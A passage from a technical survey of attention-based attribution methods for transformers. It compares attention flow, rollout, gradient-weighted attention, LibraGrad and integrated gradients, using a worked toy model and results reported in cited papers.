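Adding up the paths works here because, with only two layers, no two paths to the same token share an edge. In deeper models, paths to the same token do share edges. If two paths start along the same edge of capacity 0.2 and then separate, each could carry 0.2 on its own, but they can carry only 0.2 together. Attention flow therefore needs a maximum-flow algorithm, while rollout needs only matrix multiplication.

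### Why flow spreads credit

In the toy model, flow gives nearly the same scores as rollout. The flow scores, scaled to sum to 1, are 0.28, 0.33 and 0.39, compared with 0.30, 0.32 and 0.38 for rollout. Both methods produce the same ranking and make the same errors.

Rollout and flow scores diverge with depth. Suppose two tokens are each at the end of a six-layer path, one with a weight of 0.8 on every edge and the other with 0.4. Rollout gives the first path 64 times the weight of the second (0.262 against 0.0041), while flow gives it only twice the weight. In their six-layer model, Abnar and Zuidema found that flow spread its scores across the most attended tokens without distinguishing sharply between them.

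A ceiling on the scores adds to this effect. Each row of A sums to 1, so at most 1 unit of flow can leave the final state and no token can score above 1. Several tokens can reach that ceiling at once, because each token's score is calculated separately, using the full capacity of the network. This is why the toy scores add up to 1.8, although the capacity leaving CLS is only 1.

Rollout is a valid flow through the same network. One unit starts at the final CLS state, and each position divides what it receives in proportion to its row of A. No position receives more than 1, so no link carries more than its weight. A token's flow score is therefore never lower than its rollout score. Abnar and Zuidema similarly describe flow as measuring how much of a token's identity could reach the upper layers, while rollout measures how much does so if the weights are exact proportions. They consider flow's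 looser reading of the weights useful because treating them as proportions already relies on many simplifications.

The pipe analogy is weakest at the conservation rule. A transformer position can pass its value vector to any number of other positions without using it up, whereas water that leaves through one pipe can't also leave through another. In layer 1 of the toy model, each position's attention weights sum to 1, but the three positions together put a total weight of 1.6 on "key" and 0.4 on CLS. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026), which uses attention to assign credit to individual tokens when training language models, identifies this lack of conservation as a problem. Its method, FlowTracer, reweights the links so that conservation holds for the influence that reaches the answer.

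### Cost

Abnar and Zuidema give the time complexity of attention flow as O(d²n⁴) and that of rollout as O(dn²), for d layers and n tokens. The graph has about dn² edges, and the bound for flow is the square of that number. For 12 layers and 20 tokens, flow takes about 23 million steps and rollout takes 4,800. For 32 layers and 2,048 tokens, the graph has 134 million edges, so flow takes about 18 quadrillion steps.

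These are upper bounds, and newer algorithms have much lower ones. In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) list several, the best of which is nearly proportional to the number of edges. They used an older algorithm, which took 2.3 seconds to score a ten-word sentence, compared with 0.15 seconds for rollout and 2.7 seconds for integrated gradients, a gradient-based method. The running time is therefore tolerable for a sentence but remains an obstacle for long documents. *FlowPrune* addresses this by pruning the flow network. In *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) suggest skipping or averaging layers and grouping tokens, which shrinks the graph but changes the scores.

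### The claim that flows are Shapley values

Attention flow gained a theoretical argument in its favor when Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, connected it to the Shapley value, the rule from game theory that Herasimchyk and colleagues used to measure the residual weight. When any number of players share a payoff, a player's Shapley value is the average amount that the player adds on joining, taken over all possible orders of joining. It is the only rule with four properties:

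- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole payoff.
- Symmetry: two players who always add the same amount receive the same share.
- Null player: a player who never adds anything receives nothing.
- Additivity: a player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of its shares in each.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky define a game whose players are nodes from one layer, such as the input tokens. A group's payoff is the total flow when the layer's other nodes are blocked. They run the maximum-flow algorithm once on the whole graph and score each token by the flow through it. Their proof that these scores are Shapley values depends on the claim that blocking one token leaves the flow through the others unchanged, because tokens in the same layer have no edges between them. If so, a token would add the same amount to the payoff regardless of which tokens had joined the group before it, and its average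 contribution would equal that amount.

Metzger and colleagues showed that this step fails because tokens can share limited capacity elsewhere in the network. Suppose a node attends to two tokens with a weight of 0.5 each, and only one link, also with a weight of 0.5, leads to this node from the layer above. The maximum flow is 0.5 with either token alone or with both. Adding the second token doesn't increase the flow, so each token's Shapley value is 0.25. A maximum-flow algorithm might well assign 0.5 to one token and 0 to the other, which violates symmetry.

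The same thing happens in the toy model. The token "key" allows a flow of 0.5 on its own, but it adds nothing once "cabinets" and CLS are included, because those two already use all the capacity leaving the final CLS state. Averaging each token's contribution over all six orders gives Shapley values of 0.25 for "key", 0.30 for "cabinets" and 0.45 for CLS, which differ from their separate flow scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7.

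Metzger and colleagues therefore changed the game's payoff. They compute a separate maximum flow for each token, as Abnar and Zuidema did, and define a group's payoff as the sum of its members' scores. Each token now adds its own score to any group it joins, so the scores are Shapley values by construction. Metzger and colleagues correctly call this correspondence trivial. In the toy model, the payoff of all three tokens would be 1.8, which is more than the network can carry.

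### Many maximum flows and the barrier term

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht objected instead that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's scores depend on the route the flow takes. The maximum flow has a unique value but usually more than one possible route. If the toy network sends flow to all three tokens at once, the maximum is 1. Depending on how each position divides what it receives, the share that ends at "key" can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, at "cabinets" from 0 to 0.6, and at CLS from 0.2 to 0.7. A given game has only one set of Shapley values, so these scores can't be Shapley values.

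To test whether this matters in practice, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht built each graph twice, the second time with every edge reversed and the source and sink swapped. The two versions are equivalent and have the same maximum flow value, but the solver returned different flows, and therefore different token scores, for every sentence they tried. The objection doesn't affect Abnar and Zuidema's original scores, because each is the value of a separate maximum flow.

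Their remedy is a log barrier, a standard device in optimization. Instead of maximizing the value |f| of the flow alone, they minimize

−|f| − μ · Σₑ [log f(e) + log(c(e) − f(e))]

where the sum runs over the edges and μ is a small positive number. The penalty grows without limit as an edge becomes empty or full, so the solution keeps away from both extremes. The penalty is also strictly convex, which means that it curves upwards in every direction and has only one lowest point. To come within ε of the true maximum on a graph with m edges, it's enough to set μ to ε/(2m) or less.

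In the toy model, a very weak barrier gives about 0.27 to "key", 0.32 to "cabinets" and 0.41 to CLS. The barrier makes the answer unique, but the choice of barrier is a convention. Many other strictly convex penalties would also select a single flow, possibly a different one. The barrier favors half-full links, and nothing in the transformer corresponds to that preference. Rollout is also a maximum flow in this network, but its rule for choosing a route comes from the way attention mixes states.

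The barrier doesn't deal with competition between tokens either. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's proof repeats the step that Metzger and colleagues had refuted, and it works only because it defines a group's payoff as the sum of its members' shares in a flow computed once for the whole graph. This again makes the result true by definition.

### What the Shapley property is worth

Any list of numbers is a set of Shapley values for some game, since the payoff of a group can be defined as the sum of its members' numbers. This holds for rollout scores and raw attention weights, although Ethayarajh and Jurafsky claim that no such game exists for them. Their argument assumes that when a token is absent, its attention passes to the other tokens, which rules out one natural game but not all games.

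Ethayarajh and Jurafsky make a similar claim about leave-one-out scores, the effects of removing one token at a time, but the toy model is a counterexample. Its tokens' contributions add up, so each token changes the output by the same amount whichever others are blank. The blank-out effects of +0.60, −0.32 and 0 are therefore the Shapley values of the game whose payoff is the model's output. In real transformers, contributions interact, so leave-one-out scores and Shapley values will generally differ. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky are right that leave-one-out scores can miss redundancy. If either of two tokens would be enough for the prediction, removing one at a time changes nothing and both score zero.

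The choice of payoff therefore matters far more than the Shapley property. In the toy model, CLS has the largest Shapley value when the payoff is the total flow, but it is a null player and gets zero when the payoff is the output. Both results satisfy all four axioms, but only the second describes how the tokens affect the prediction. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest, for example, that a token with no flow in one layer but some in the layer below must have given up all its information about the label by then. The null-player property doesn't support this, because it guarantees only that the token adds nothing to the flow.

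Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that their result holds only for total flow, which they say reflects the model's confidence but not whether its prediction is correct. Even the link to confidence is doubtful. When the flow starts from a single final state, the total over all tokens is always exactly 1, however confident the prediction is, because rollout already achieves that value and the capacities in the final state's row allow no more. If all the final states serve as sources, the total can vary, but it still depends only on attention weights.

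An example from Metzger and colleagues illustrates the gap. They gave a sentiment classifier based on RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, the sentence "John is a good killer". It assigned a probability of 0.89 to negative sentiment and 0.01 to positive. With a smiley at the end, the probabilities were 0.10 and 0.59, so ablating the smiley changes the predicted class. Yet attention flow still ranked "killer" highest among the ordinary tokens, even in the sentence with the smiley. Metzger and colleagues also found individual heads whose flow went entirely to the smiley, which suggests that averaging the heads had hidden this.

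Those single-head results need some caution because Metzger and colleagues follow one head number through all the layers, which ignores the mixing of heads between layers. They argue that heads tend to keep their tasks from layer to layer, but they base this on their impressions from examples and did not test it.

### Decoders and encoder-decoder models

The constructions so far suit encoders, in which every position can attend to every other. For a decoder, which generates text token by token under a causal mask, Metzger and colleagues keep only the links that the mask allows. The flow runs between an input token and the final state at the latest position, from which the model predicts the next token.

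Some translation models have both an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. For these models, Metzger and colleagues join the encoder and decoder graphs. Each decoder layer can also attend to the encoder's final states, so they link those states to every decoder layer, with the corresponding attention weights as capacities. The maximum flow then scores source words for each word of the translation. To score an earlier word of the translation, they use the decoder graph alone. *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) had already computed flows from decoder layers back to source words.

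The causal mask biases attention flow, as it does rollout, though in a different way. Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, work out the case in which every link has the same capacity c. Let the token be at position s and the answer at position t. One route from the token moves to some position between s and t in the first layer, stays there, and moves to t in the last layer. There are t − s + 1 such routes, one for each position in between, and no two share a link. Each can carry c, and exactly t − s + 1 useful links leave the token, so the maximum flow is

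c · (t − s + 1)

Flow therefore grows in proportion to the distance from the answer, whatever the text contains.

Real attention weights aren't equal, but the rows of A still sum to 1, which produces a similar pattern. Flow from position s to the answer must enter the answer's final state from a position between s and t, so it can't exceed the sum of the answer's last-layer weights over those positions. Jin and colleagues found that flow always reached this bound in the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, one of the models they tested. The scores in that model were therefore running totals of a single row of the last attention matrix, and the other 27 layers didn't affect them. These totals can only rise as s moves towards the start of the text. Across three Qwen3 models, flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts.

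In the three-token example of uniform causal attention, the last position's row of A is (0.17, 0.17, 0.67). With two layers, the flow scores are 0.50, 0.33 and 0.67. With five or more, they are 1.00, 0.83 and 0.67, which are the running totals of that row from right to left. Rollout would eventually give nearly all the weight to the first token, while the flow scores stay at these more even values.

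Metzger and colleagues were aware of a position bias and tried to remove it. They require that, if all weights equal c, every token should score c after correction. To achieve this, they divide the flow from token m to position n by

1 + (O − (n − m)) − m

where O is the number of tokens. But m cancels, leaving 1 + O − n, which is the same for every token. As printed, the correction can't change the ranking at all. They also describe the bias as favoring later tokens, whereas the result for equal capacities shows that it favors earlier ones. In their own experiments with GPT-2 and DialoGPT, a dialogue model, the first token always received the most flow. They suggest that DialoGPT may have learned this from the short messages in its training data, but the shape of the graph, together with attention sinks, is explanation enough.

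Dividing by t − s + 1 does meet their requirement, but it overcorrects when the flow equals the running total. In the three-token example, the scores become 0.33, 0.42 and 0.67, so the last token now has the highest score. In general, each corrected score is the average of the answer's last-layer weights from position s onwards, and the residual connection makes the last of these weights at least 0.5. Subtracting each token's uncorrected score from its predecessor's would remove the slope, but it would only recover the last layer's weights.

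Jin and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring each token on its single best path, so the number of paths no longer affects the score. One version, the widest path, chooses the path whose smallest capacity is largest. Their own method, RIFT, treats a link of capacity c as an electrical resistance of 1/c and chooses the path with the lowest total resistance, which penalizes every weak link and not just the weakest. If all capacities are equal, every token gets the same score. In their tests, RIFT predicted the effect of replacing a token far better than attention flow did, but it still uses only attention weights. In the toy model, both versions rank CLS first and "key" last, as rollout and flow do.

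### Capacities from gradients

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's generalized attention flow keeps the maximum-flow calculation but allows other capacities. Let y be the model output under examination, such as the score of the predicted class. The gradient ∂y/∂W is the rate at which y changes with an attention weight. They define three versions, each averaged over the heads of a layer:

- AF (attention flow) uses the attention weights W.
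- GF (attention gradient flow) uses the positive part of the gradient, max(0, ∂y/∂W).
- AGF (attention-times-gradient flow) uses the positive part of the product, max(0, W · ∂y/∂W).

All three use the log barrier. The graph adds a source node linked to every final state and a sink node linked from every input token. Unlike Abnar and Zuidema's graph, it has no term for the residual connection. In AF, all the final states count as sources, even if the classifier uses only CLS. In GF and AGF, the unused states drop out because their last-layer attention doesn't affect the output, so its gradient is zero.

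In the toy model, AGF gives the layer 2 links from CLS to the "key" and "cabinets" positions capacities of 0.30 and 0.04. In layer 1, the links from the "key", "cabinets" and CLS positions to the token "key" have capacities of 0.12, 0.16 and 0.12. Every other capacity is zero. The maximum flow to "key" is 0.12 through the "key" position plus 0.04 through "cabinets", or 0.16 in all, and the tokens "cabinets" and CLS score zero. Zero is correct for CLS, but blanking "cabinets" changes the output by 0.32. AGF misses this effect because capacities can't be negative, so they can't represent evidence against the prediction.

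Gradient-based capacities also no longer sum to 1 in each row. If they are much smaller in one layer than in the rest, that layer limits the flow, and differences between links in other layers may hardly affect the scores. Even so, when Azarkhalili and Libbrecht masked the top-scored tokens, AGF had the best results of 14 methods on four of five text-classification datasets, while AF's results were unremarkable. Both use the same barrier, so the improvement must come from the gradients.

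## Multiplying attention weights by their gradients

The gradients that improved generalized attention flow can also score links directly, without a flow network. Attention-times-gradient multiplies an attention weight by the output's derivative with respect to that weight. The product estimates the effect of zeroing the link, with much less computation than zeroing links and measuring the effect.

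### A first-order estimate of link zeroing

Let a be the weight of one link and y(a) the output as a function of that weight, with the rest of the row left as it is. Link zeroing measures y(a) − y(0). Extending the tangent line at a down to zero gives

y(0) ≈ y(a) − a · ∂y/∂a

and therefore

y(a) − y(0) ≈ a · ∂y/∂a

The error is half of a² times the output's second derivative at some point between 0 and a. It is zero if the output is linear in a, and it tends to be small if a is small.

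In layer 2 of the toy model, the derivative of the output with respect to each weight in the CLS row is half the state that the weight applies to. The derivatives are 0.75 for "key", 0.10 for "cabinets" and −0.05 for CLS. Multiplying them by the weights 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 gives scores of 0.30, 0.04 and −0.01. Each score exactly equals the effect of zeroing that link, because the toy output is linear in those weights. The scores add up to 0.33, the effect of zeroing the whole head.

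The layer 1 scores need one more factor, the output's dependence on the position that does the reading. Raising the layer 1 state of "key" or "cabinets" by 1 raises the output by 0.2, and raising that of CLS by 1 raises it by 0.6. The full set of scores is:

| Reading position | Link to "key" | Link to "cabinets" | Link to CLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| "key", layer 1 | 0.12 | −0.02 | 0 |
| "cabinets", layer 1 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0 |
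| CLS, layer 1 | 0.12 | −0.18 | 0 |
| CLS, layer 2 | 0.30 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

Each score is the exact effect of zeroing that one link, but scores from different layers overlap. Zeroing the layer 1 link from "key" to itself lowers the output by 0.12, and zeroing the layer 2 link from CLS to "key" lowers it by 0.30. Zeroing both lowers it by 0.30 rather than the sum, 0.42, because the layer 2 cut already blocks everything the layer 1 link supplies.

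The method is attractive because it needs little compute. One forward run and one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, give the derivatives for every link at once. Ablating each link separately for the 20-token sentence in GPT-2 small would take 30,240 runs.

### What the gradient adds

The chain rule shows what the derivative contains. For a link from position i to position j in head h,

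∂y/∂Aₕ(i,j) = g(i) · (vₕ(j) Oₕ)

where vₕ(j) Oₕ is the projected value vector, as in the value-aware versions of rollout, and g(i) is the gradient of y with respect to the layer's attention output at position i. The dot product is large if the vector that the link delivers points in a direction that raises the output.

Rollout leaves out both factors. With gradient weighting, a large weight on a short value vector gets a low score, so attention sinks should lose most of the score that rollout gives them. The gradient g(i) accounts for everything above the link, including normalization, feed-forward layers and later attention, but it approximates each of these as linear around the actual run.

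The product also has a sign, which depends on the chosen output. If −y is the score for a plural verb in the toy model, the layer 2 scores for the plural are −0.30, −0.04 and +0.01. A language model has a separate output for every word in its vocabulary, so a user has to decide what to explain. The score for "is" may rise because the model predicts a verb, whether singular or plural. Subtracting the score for "are" isolates the choice between singular and plural.

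Because the derivative treats each weight as free to move on its own, the product doesn't estimate link masking.

### Chefer, Gur and Wolf's update rule

Scores for links still have to become scores for tokens. The most widely used recipe comes from Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*. In each layer, they set negative products to zero and average over the heads:

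Ā = average over heads of max(0, A ⊙ ∂y/∂A)

where ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry. They then work upwards from the first layer, updating a matrix R of token scores:

R ← R + ĀR

R starts as the identity matrix, because before any attention each position contains only its own token. The first R on the right represents the residual connection, and ĀR adds what attention brings in from other positions, which may already contain a mix of tokens. The rule is rollout with I + Ā in place of 0.5I + 0.5W. For a classifier, the token scores are the CLS row of the final R.

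After layer 1 of the toy model, the rows of R are (1.12, 0, 0) for "key", (0.16, 1, 0) for "cabinets" and (0.12, 0, 1) for CLS. Layer 2 adds 0.30 times the first row and 0.04 times the second to the CLS row:

- "key": 0.12 + 0.30 × 1.12 + 0.04 × 0.16 = 0.46
- "cabinets": 0 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.04

CLS keeps its initial score of 1, which users normally discard. The two words are now in the right order, unlike in rollout and attention flow. But the method gives "cabinets" a small positive score, 0.04, even though blanking it changes the output by −0.32. Clipping removed its negative links in layer 1. The 0.04 comes from the layer 2 link to the "cabinets" position, whose state is positive only because of what it received from "key".

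The sizes of the scores are hard to interpret. Of the 0.46 for "key", 0.42 is the sum of the scores of CLS's links to it in the two layers. The rest comes from multiplying layer 2 scores by layer 1 scores. This multiplication counts layer 2 twice, since the gradient in layer 1 already includes the effect of layer 2.

The products also make the result depend on the scale of the output. Multiplying the output by ten multiplies the single-layer terms by ten and the products by a hundred, so the ratio of the score for "key" to the score for "cabinets" rises from 12 to 21. This may matter little in practice. Chefer and colleagues observe that the gradients typically make the attention part of R small, and R is then close to the identity plus the sum of the layers' Ā matrices.

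*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) introduced an earlier version of the method, which multiplies the gradient by a relevance score instead of the raw attention weight. Layer-wise relevance propagation computes this score by starting with a relevance of 1 at the chosen class and passing it down through the network. It divides each unit's relevance among that unit's inputs in proportion to their contributions, so the total should stay the same from layer to layer.

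In a transformer, multiplying two matrices that both depend on the input does not preserve the total relevance. At a residual connection, the total can be right while the individual relevance scores become enormous, as when contributions of 1,000 and −999 add up to 1. Chefer and colleagues therefore rescale the relevance at both operations.

The generic version omitted relevance propagation and scored almost as well. On a vision transformer, Chefer and colleagues removed image patches from the highest score to the lowest and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better. The relevance version scored 17.0, the generic version 17.3 and rollout 20.1. Relevance propagation also needs custom code for every type of layer, while the generic version needs only the attention matrices and their gradients.

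### Keeping or clipping the negative scores

Keeping the negative products in the same update rule gives "key" 0.46 and "cabinets" −0.145 in the toy model. The sign for "cabinets" is now right, but the effect is still too small. Most published methods clip the negative products, and clipping mostly does better in the experiments, even though it seems to discard useful information.

Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021), in *Grad-SAM*, provide the clearest comparison on text. Their method clips the negative products and then sums each token's scores over every reading position, head and layer, without any multiplication between layers. They fine-tuned BERT on four classification tasks, kept only the top-scored 20 or 30 percent of the tokens, masked the rest and measured how well the model still classified the text. The F1 scores on news articles and film reviews were:

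| Score used to rank tokens | News articles | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.855 | 0.837 |
| Attention × gradient, signed | 0.778 | 0.743 |
| Gradient alone, clipped | 0.911 | 0.946 |
| Attention × gradient, clipped (Grad-SAM) | 0.921 | 0.949 |
| No masking | 0.942 | 0.957 |

Signed products did worse than attention weights alone. Clipped gradients without attention weights did nearly as well as the full method, so in this test clipping mattered much more than multiplying by the weight. Barkan and colleagues explain that many links have near-zero weights and negative gradients. Summed across BERT-base's 144 heads, these small negative terms can outweigh the few large positive ones.

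The Grad-SAM paper also measured how much accuracy fell when the top 20 percent of tokens were masked. On short film-review sentences, it fell by 19.5 points with clipped scores and 15.2 with signed ones. Clipped scores also caused larger drops on the other three datasets, but by smaller margins. The paper's claim that Grad-SAM beats every alternative is not quite right, because on news articles, masking by CLS's attention weights lowered accuracy by 17.7 points and masking by Grad-SAM lowered it by only 14.0.

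These tests measure how well the scores identify words that support the correct class, and sums of signed products do this poorly. The tests do not measure whether negative scores correctly identify evidence against the class, but the poor result is a reason to doubt both the positive and the negative scores.

Clipping negative scores to zero hides words that count against the prediction. Clipping before averaging over heads can also overstate words whose scores are positive in some heads and negative in others. Suppose one head's link to a word scores +0.3 and another head's link to the same word scores −0.3. Zeroing both links would change the prediction little, to first order. Averaging the scores first gives the word zero, but clipping them first gives it 0.15.

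*DEX-AR* (2026) reports similar results for clipping gradients in models that generate text about an image. In LLaVA, clipping raised the overlap between the highlighted region and the annotated one from 24.5 to 33.1 percent. The gain was only 0.65 points in PaliGemma and 2 points in Florence-2. Greater overlap shows that the scores are more plausible to people, but doesn't show that they are faithful to the model.

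In *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, Cui, Fan and Chen (2026) examined when signed scores work by running Chefer and colleagues' update on a vision transformer with positive, signed and absolute gradients. In pictures with two kinds of animal, signed gradients gave the target animal positive scores and the other negative scores, while keeping only positive gradients often gave both animals positive scores. Absolute gradients could not distinguish the classes.

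The signed scores were hard to read in pictures of a single object. Cui and colleagues suggest that all 1,000 classes depend on the same region in such pictures, so the negative scores reflect a mixture of 999 alternatives. The maps became clearer when they introduced a specific second class for comparison. Their evidence is mainly example images, but it fits the case of "is" and "are", where a negative score is also easier to understand because the alternative is clear.

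Running the clipped method again for the competing answer can recover some of the lost evidence. In the toy model, making the plural verb the target flips the sign of every product before clipping, so the update gives "cabinets" 0.18 and "key" zero. Together, the two runs show which word favors which verb form.

### Weighting heads and choosing layers

While attention-times-gradient multiplies each attention weight by its own gradient, *GMAR* (2025) uses gradients to give each head a single weight in rollout. It measures the size of a head's gradients by either adding their absolute values (the L1 norm) or taking the square root of the sum of their squares (the L2 norm). It then divides this size by the total over all heads to get the head's weight, and uses a weighted average of the heads in place of rollout's equal average.

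When the top-scored pixels were removed from a vision transformer's input, the area under the curve was 12.2 with rollout and 10.6 with either norm, where lower is better. Grad-CAM, an older gradient method, reached 10.1. The improvement over equal weights is plausible, but both norms discard the sign, so a head that strongly opposes the prediction counts as much as one that strongly supports it. Within each head, the method still uses raw attention and ignores the value vectors. In the toy model, each layer has only one head, so the head weight is always 1 and the gradients have no effect.

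The results also depend on which layers and rows are used. In their 2020 study, Chefer and colleagues tested their relevance method by again removing the highest-scored patches first, so a lower area under the accuracy curve is better. The area was 17.0 with all layers, 18.0 with the last layer alone and 27.3 with a single layer near the input. The last layer alone did almost as well as all layers, while the CLS row of an early layer did much worse.

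An early layer's scores are more informative when summed over every reading position. In the toy model, the signed layer 1 scores sum to 0.40 for "key" and −0.22 for "cabinets". Adding the parts that bypass attention in that layer, 0.20 and −0.10, gives exactly the blank-out effects of 0.60 and −0.32. At the first layer, each position still holds only its own token's information, so it is clear which token's information each link carries.

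Grad-SAM includes every position, but it also sums over layers, which counts the same information more than once. It gives "key" 0.40 from layer 1 and 0.30 from layer 2, a total of 0.70 before dividing by a constant, although the word's true effect is 0.60. In a deep model, the same evidence could enter the sum at many layers, which favors tokens whose information the model passes along repeatedly.

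### Decoder-only language models

Gradient-weighted attention takes one gradient per input for BERT and vision transformers, but a new one for every token that a decoder generates. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) introduced Grad-ELLM for models such as Llama and Mistral. It explains the logit of one generated token at a time, which is the raw score the model gives that token before the softmax turns scores into probabilities.

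For each layer, Grad-ELLM takes the gradient of this logit with respect to the attention output o at the last position. The score of input token i is

H(i) = max(0, Σ_c (∂logit/∂o_c) · λ(i) · v_c(i))

where c runs over the entries of the vectors, v(i) is the token's value vector and λ(i) is a weight. The method then adds up the scores from a selection of layers.

Grad-ELLM computes λ(i) by rescaling the query-key scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Huang and Chan do this because softmax weights are often so concentrated that nearly all tokens score close to zero. If λ(i) were the ordinary attention weight, Grad-ELLM's score would be clipped attention-times-gradient for the last position's row. In the toy model, that would give "key" 0.42 and "cabinets" 0.04, the same as Chefer and colleagues' update without the products between layers.

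The replacement makes the scores smoother, but they no longer estimate the effect of zeroing a link. For example, query-key scores of 5, 3 and 0 give softmax weights of 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01, but rescaled weights of 1, 0.6 and 0. The model weights the first token about seven times as heavily as the second, while Grad-ELLM's weights for them differ by less than a factor of two.

Because Grad-ELLM uses only the last position's row, it also credits each position's state to the token at that position, even in upper layers, where the state may contain mostly information from other positions. In Huang and Chan's own tests, it had the best average on one of two measures of faithfulness and no clear advantage on the other. They caution that it may be less suited to tests that depend on the order of the top few tokens.

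### Saturation and noise

All of these methods use the slope of the output at the actual attention weights, which can poorly predict the effect of a large change. Suppose the toy model turns its output y into a probability of a singular verb by the formula 1/(1 + e^(−20y)). At y = 0.28 the probability is 0.996 and the curve is almost flat, so attention-times-gradient predicts that zeroing the layer 2 link from CLS to "key" would lower the probability by 0.02. Zeroing the link would actually lower y to −0.02 and the probability to 0.40, a fall of 0.60.

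Saturation occurs when the model's predicted probability is so close to 1 that a small change in attention makes almost no difference, though a large one would. Taking the gradient of the logit instead of the probability avoids saturation at the final softmax, where it would only shrink all the scores by the same factor. Saturation inside the network is worse because it can shrink the scores of some links and not others, which can change their ranking. To address this, ATTATTR averages the gradients at points between zero attention and the actual weights.

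Noise is nearly the opposite problem, because the slope changes too quickly. Let the output be a + 0.05 sin(100a), a straight line with a small ripple. At a weight of 0.4, zeroing the link lowers the output by 0.44. The slope at that point is −2.3, so the gradient score is −0.93, which has the wrong sign and is about twice the size. The ripple never changes the output by more than 0.05, but it largely determines the slope. Summing over many heads may average out some of this noise, but not if the errors mostly have the same sign. The many small negative terms in BERT suggest that this can happen.

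*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) rated attention heads and feed-forward layers in language models by multiplying their activations by their gradients, then measured how well the top-rated components preserved the model's performance. On four subject-verb agreement tasks, this method did about as well as integrated gradients, with results between 1.10 and 1.26. On four arithmetic tasks, it did much worse, with a result of 0.14 on each, compared with 0.91 to 1.20 for integrated gradients.

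Saturation may explain some of the error, but probably not all of it. AttnLRP, which changes the rules of the backward pass and does not average gradients along a path, scored between 0.72 and 1.19 on the same arithmetic tasks. Much of the error may therefore come from how ordinary gradients pass through particular parts of a transformer.

### Unbalanced gradients and LibraGrad

In *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Baghshah and Pilehvar (2025) attribute this to a lack of completeness. They call a function complete if its output equals the sum of all its inputs and bias terms, each multiplied by its gradient. Networks built from linear maps and piecewise-linear activations are complete, but transformers aren't, because they multiply and divide quantities that both depend on the input.

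When inputs are scored by multiplying them by their gradients, the scores for a product of two factors add up to twice its value. For example, x · x equals 9 at x = 3, but its gradient is 6, so the score is 3 × 6 = 18. The scores for a ratio add up to zero, because doubling both the numerator and denominator leaves the ratio unchanged. Layer normalization divides a state by a measure of its own size, and Mehri and colleagues prove that its scores also add up to almost exactly zero.

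Suppose, for example, that one token contributes (3, 0) to a state and another contributes (0, 4). The model divides the sum by its length, 5, and outputs the first entry, 0.6. Input times gradient gives the first token +0.384 and the second −0.384. The second token affects the output only by making the state longer, which reduces the first entry after division.

LibraGrad leaves the model's forward run unchanged and alters the backward pass in four places:

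- In attention, it treats the softmax weights as constants, so gradients flow back through the value vectors but not through the queries and keys.
- In layer normalization, it treats the denominator as a constant.
- In smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU, it treats the nonlinear factor as a constant.
- In feed-forward layers that multiply two branches together, it halves the gradient of each branch.

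With this change, one can still take the derivative with respect to an attention weight, but the derivative no longer includes that weight's effect on attention patterns in later layers. The result is closer to the toy model, in which the weights don't depend on the input.

One deletion test measures how much damage is done by removing the top-scored patches, with higher numbers meaning more damage. On this test, with seven vision transformers, LibraGrad raised the average for Chefer and colleagues' generic method from 48.7 to 51.5. It raised the average for FullGrad+, a general method that adds up input-times-gradient scores from every layer, from 40.6 to 64.2. Mehri and colleagues conclude that special combinations of attention and gradients are unnecessary once the gradients are balanced, which is a serious challenge to the methods above for vision models.

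Normalization seems to cause most of the problem. In one model, FullGrad+ scored 71.7 with all the corrections, 65.2 without the one for attention, and 49.9 without the one for normalization, barely above the 48.0 for ordinary gradients. Removing both gave 61.2, better than removing only the normalization correction. The corrections therefore interact, and adding one by itself can lower the score.

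*Playing the network backward* (2026) separately supports the attention correction. It compared two backward passes in a vision transformer, one through the values alone and one that also went through the softmax. Adding the softmax path made the scores match the labeled object less well in every configuration. It also worsened all nine faithfulness results, although only four of the differences were statistically significant.

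Completeness can make some tokens' scores less accurate, as the two-token example shows. With a constant denominator, the first token scores 3/5 = 0.6 and the second scores zero. Removing the first token lowers the output by 0.6, so the corrected score is more accurate than the ordinary gradient's 0.384. But removing the second token raises the output from 0.6 to 1, an effect of −0.4. The ordinary gradient estimated this effect well at −0.384, while the corrected score misses it entirely. LibraGrad divides the model's output among the tokens, whereas the ordinary gradient estimates the response to a small change. LibraGrad does better on average in the deletion tests, but neither method is accurate for every token.

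Mehri and colleagues tested only vision models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a closely related procedure, RelP, to score the components of language models. It too treats the SiLU factor as a constant and halves the gradient in feed-forward layers that multiply two branches, a design that most modern language models use. Without the halving, a path's score would double at each of these layers, so a path through ten of them would get a score 1,024 times too high.

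## Integrated gradients over attention weights

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by averaging the slope along a path from a baseline to the actual values. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method for scoring inputs such as pixels and words. ATTATTR applies it to attention weights.

### Averaging the slope

Let F be the model's output, x the input and x′ a baseline that represents missing input, such as a black image. The score of entry i is

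IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x(i) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to its actual value. The integral is the average slope along that line, and the factor in front is the distance covered.

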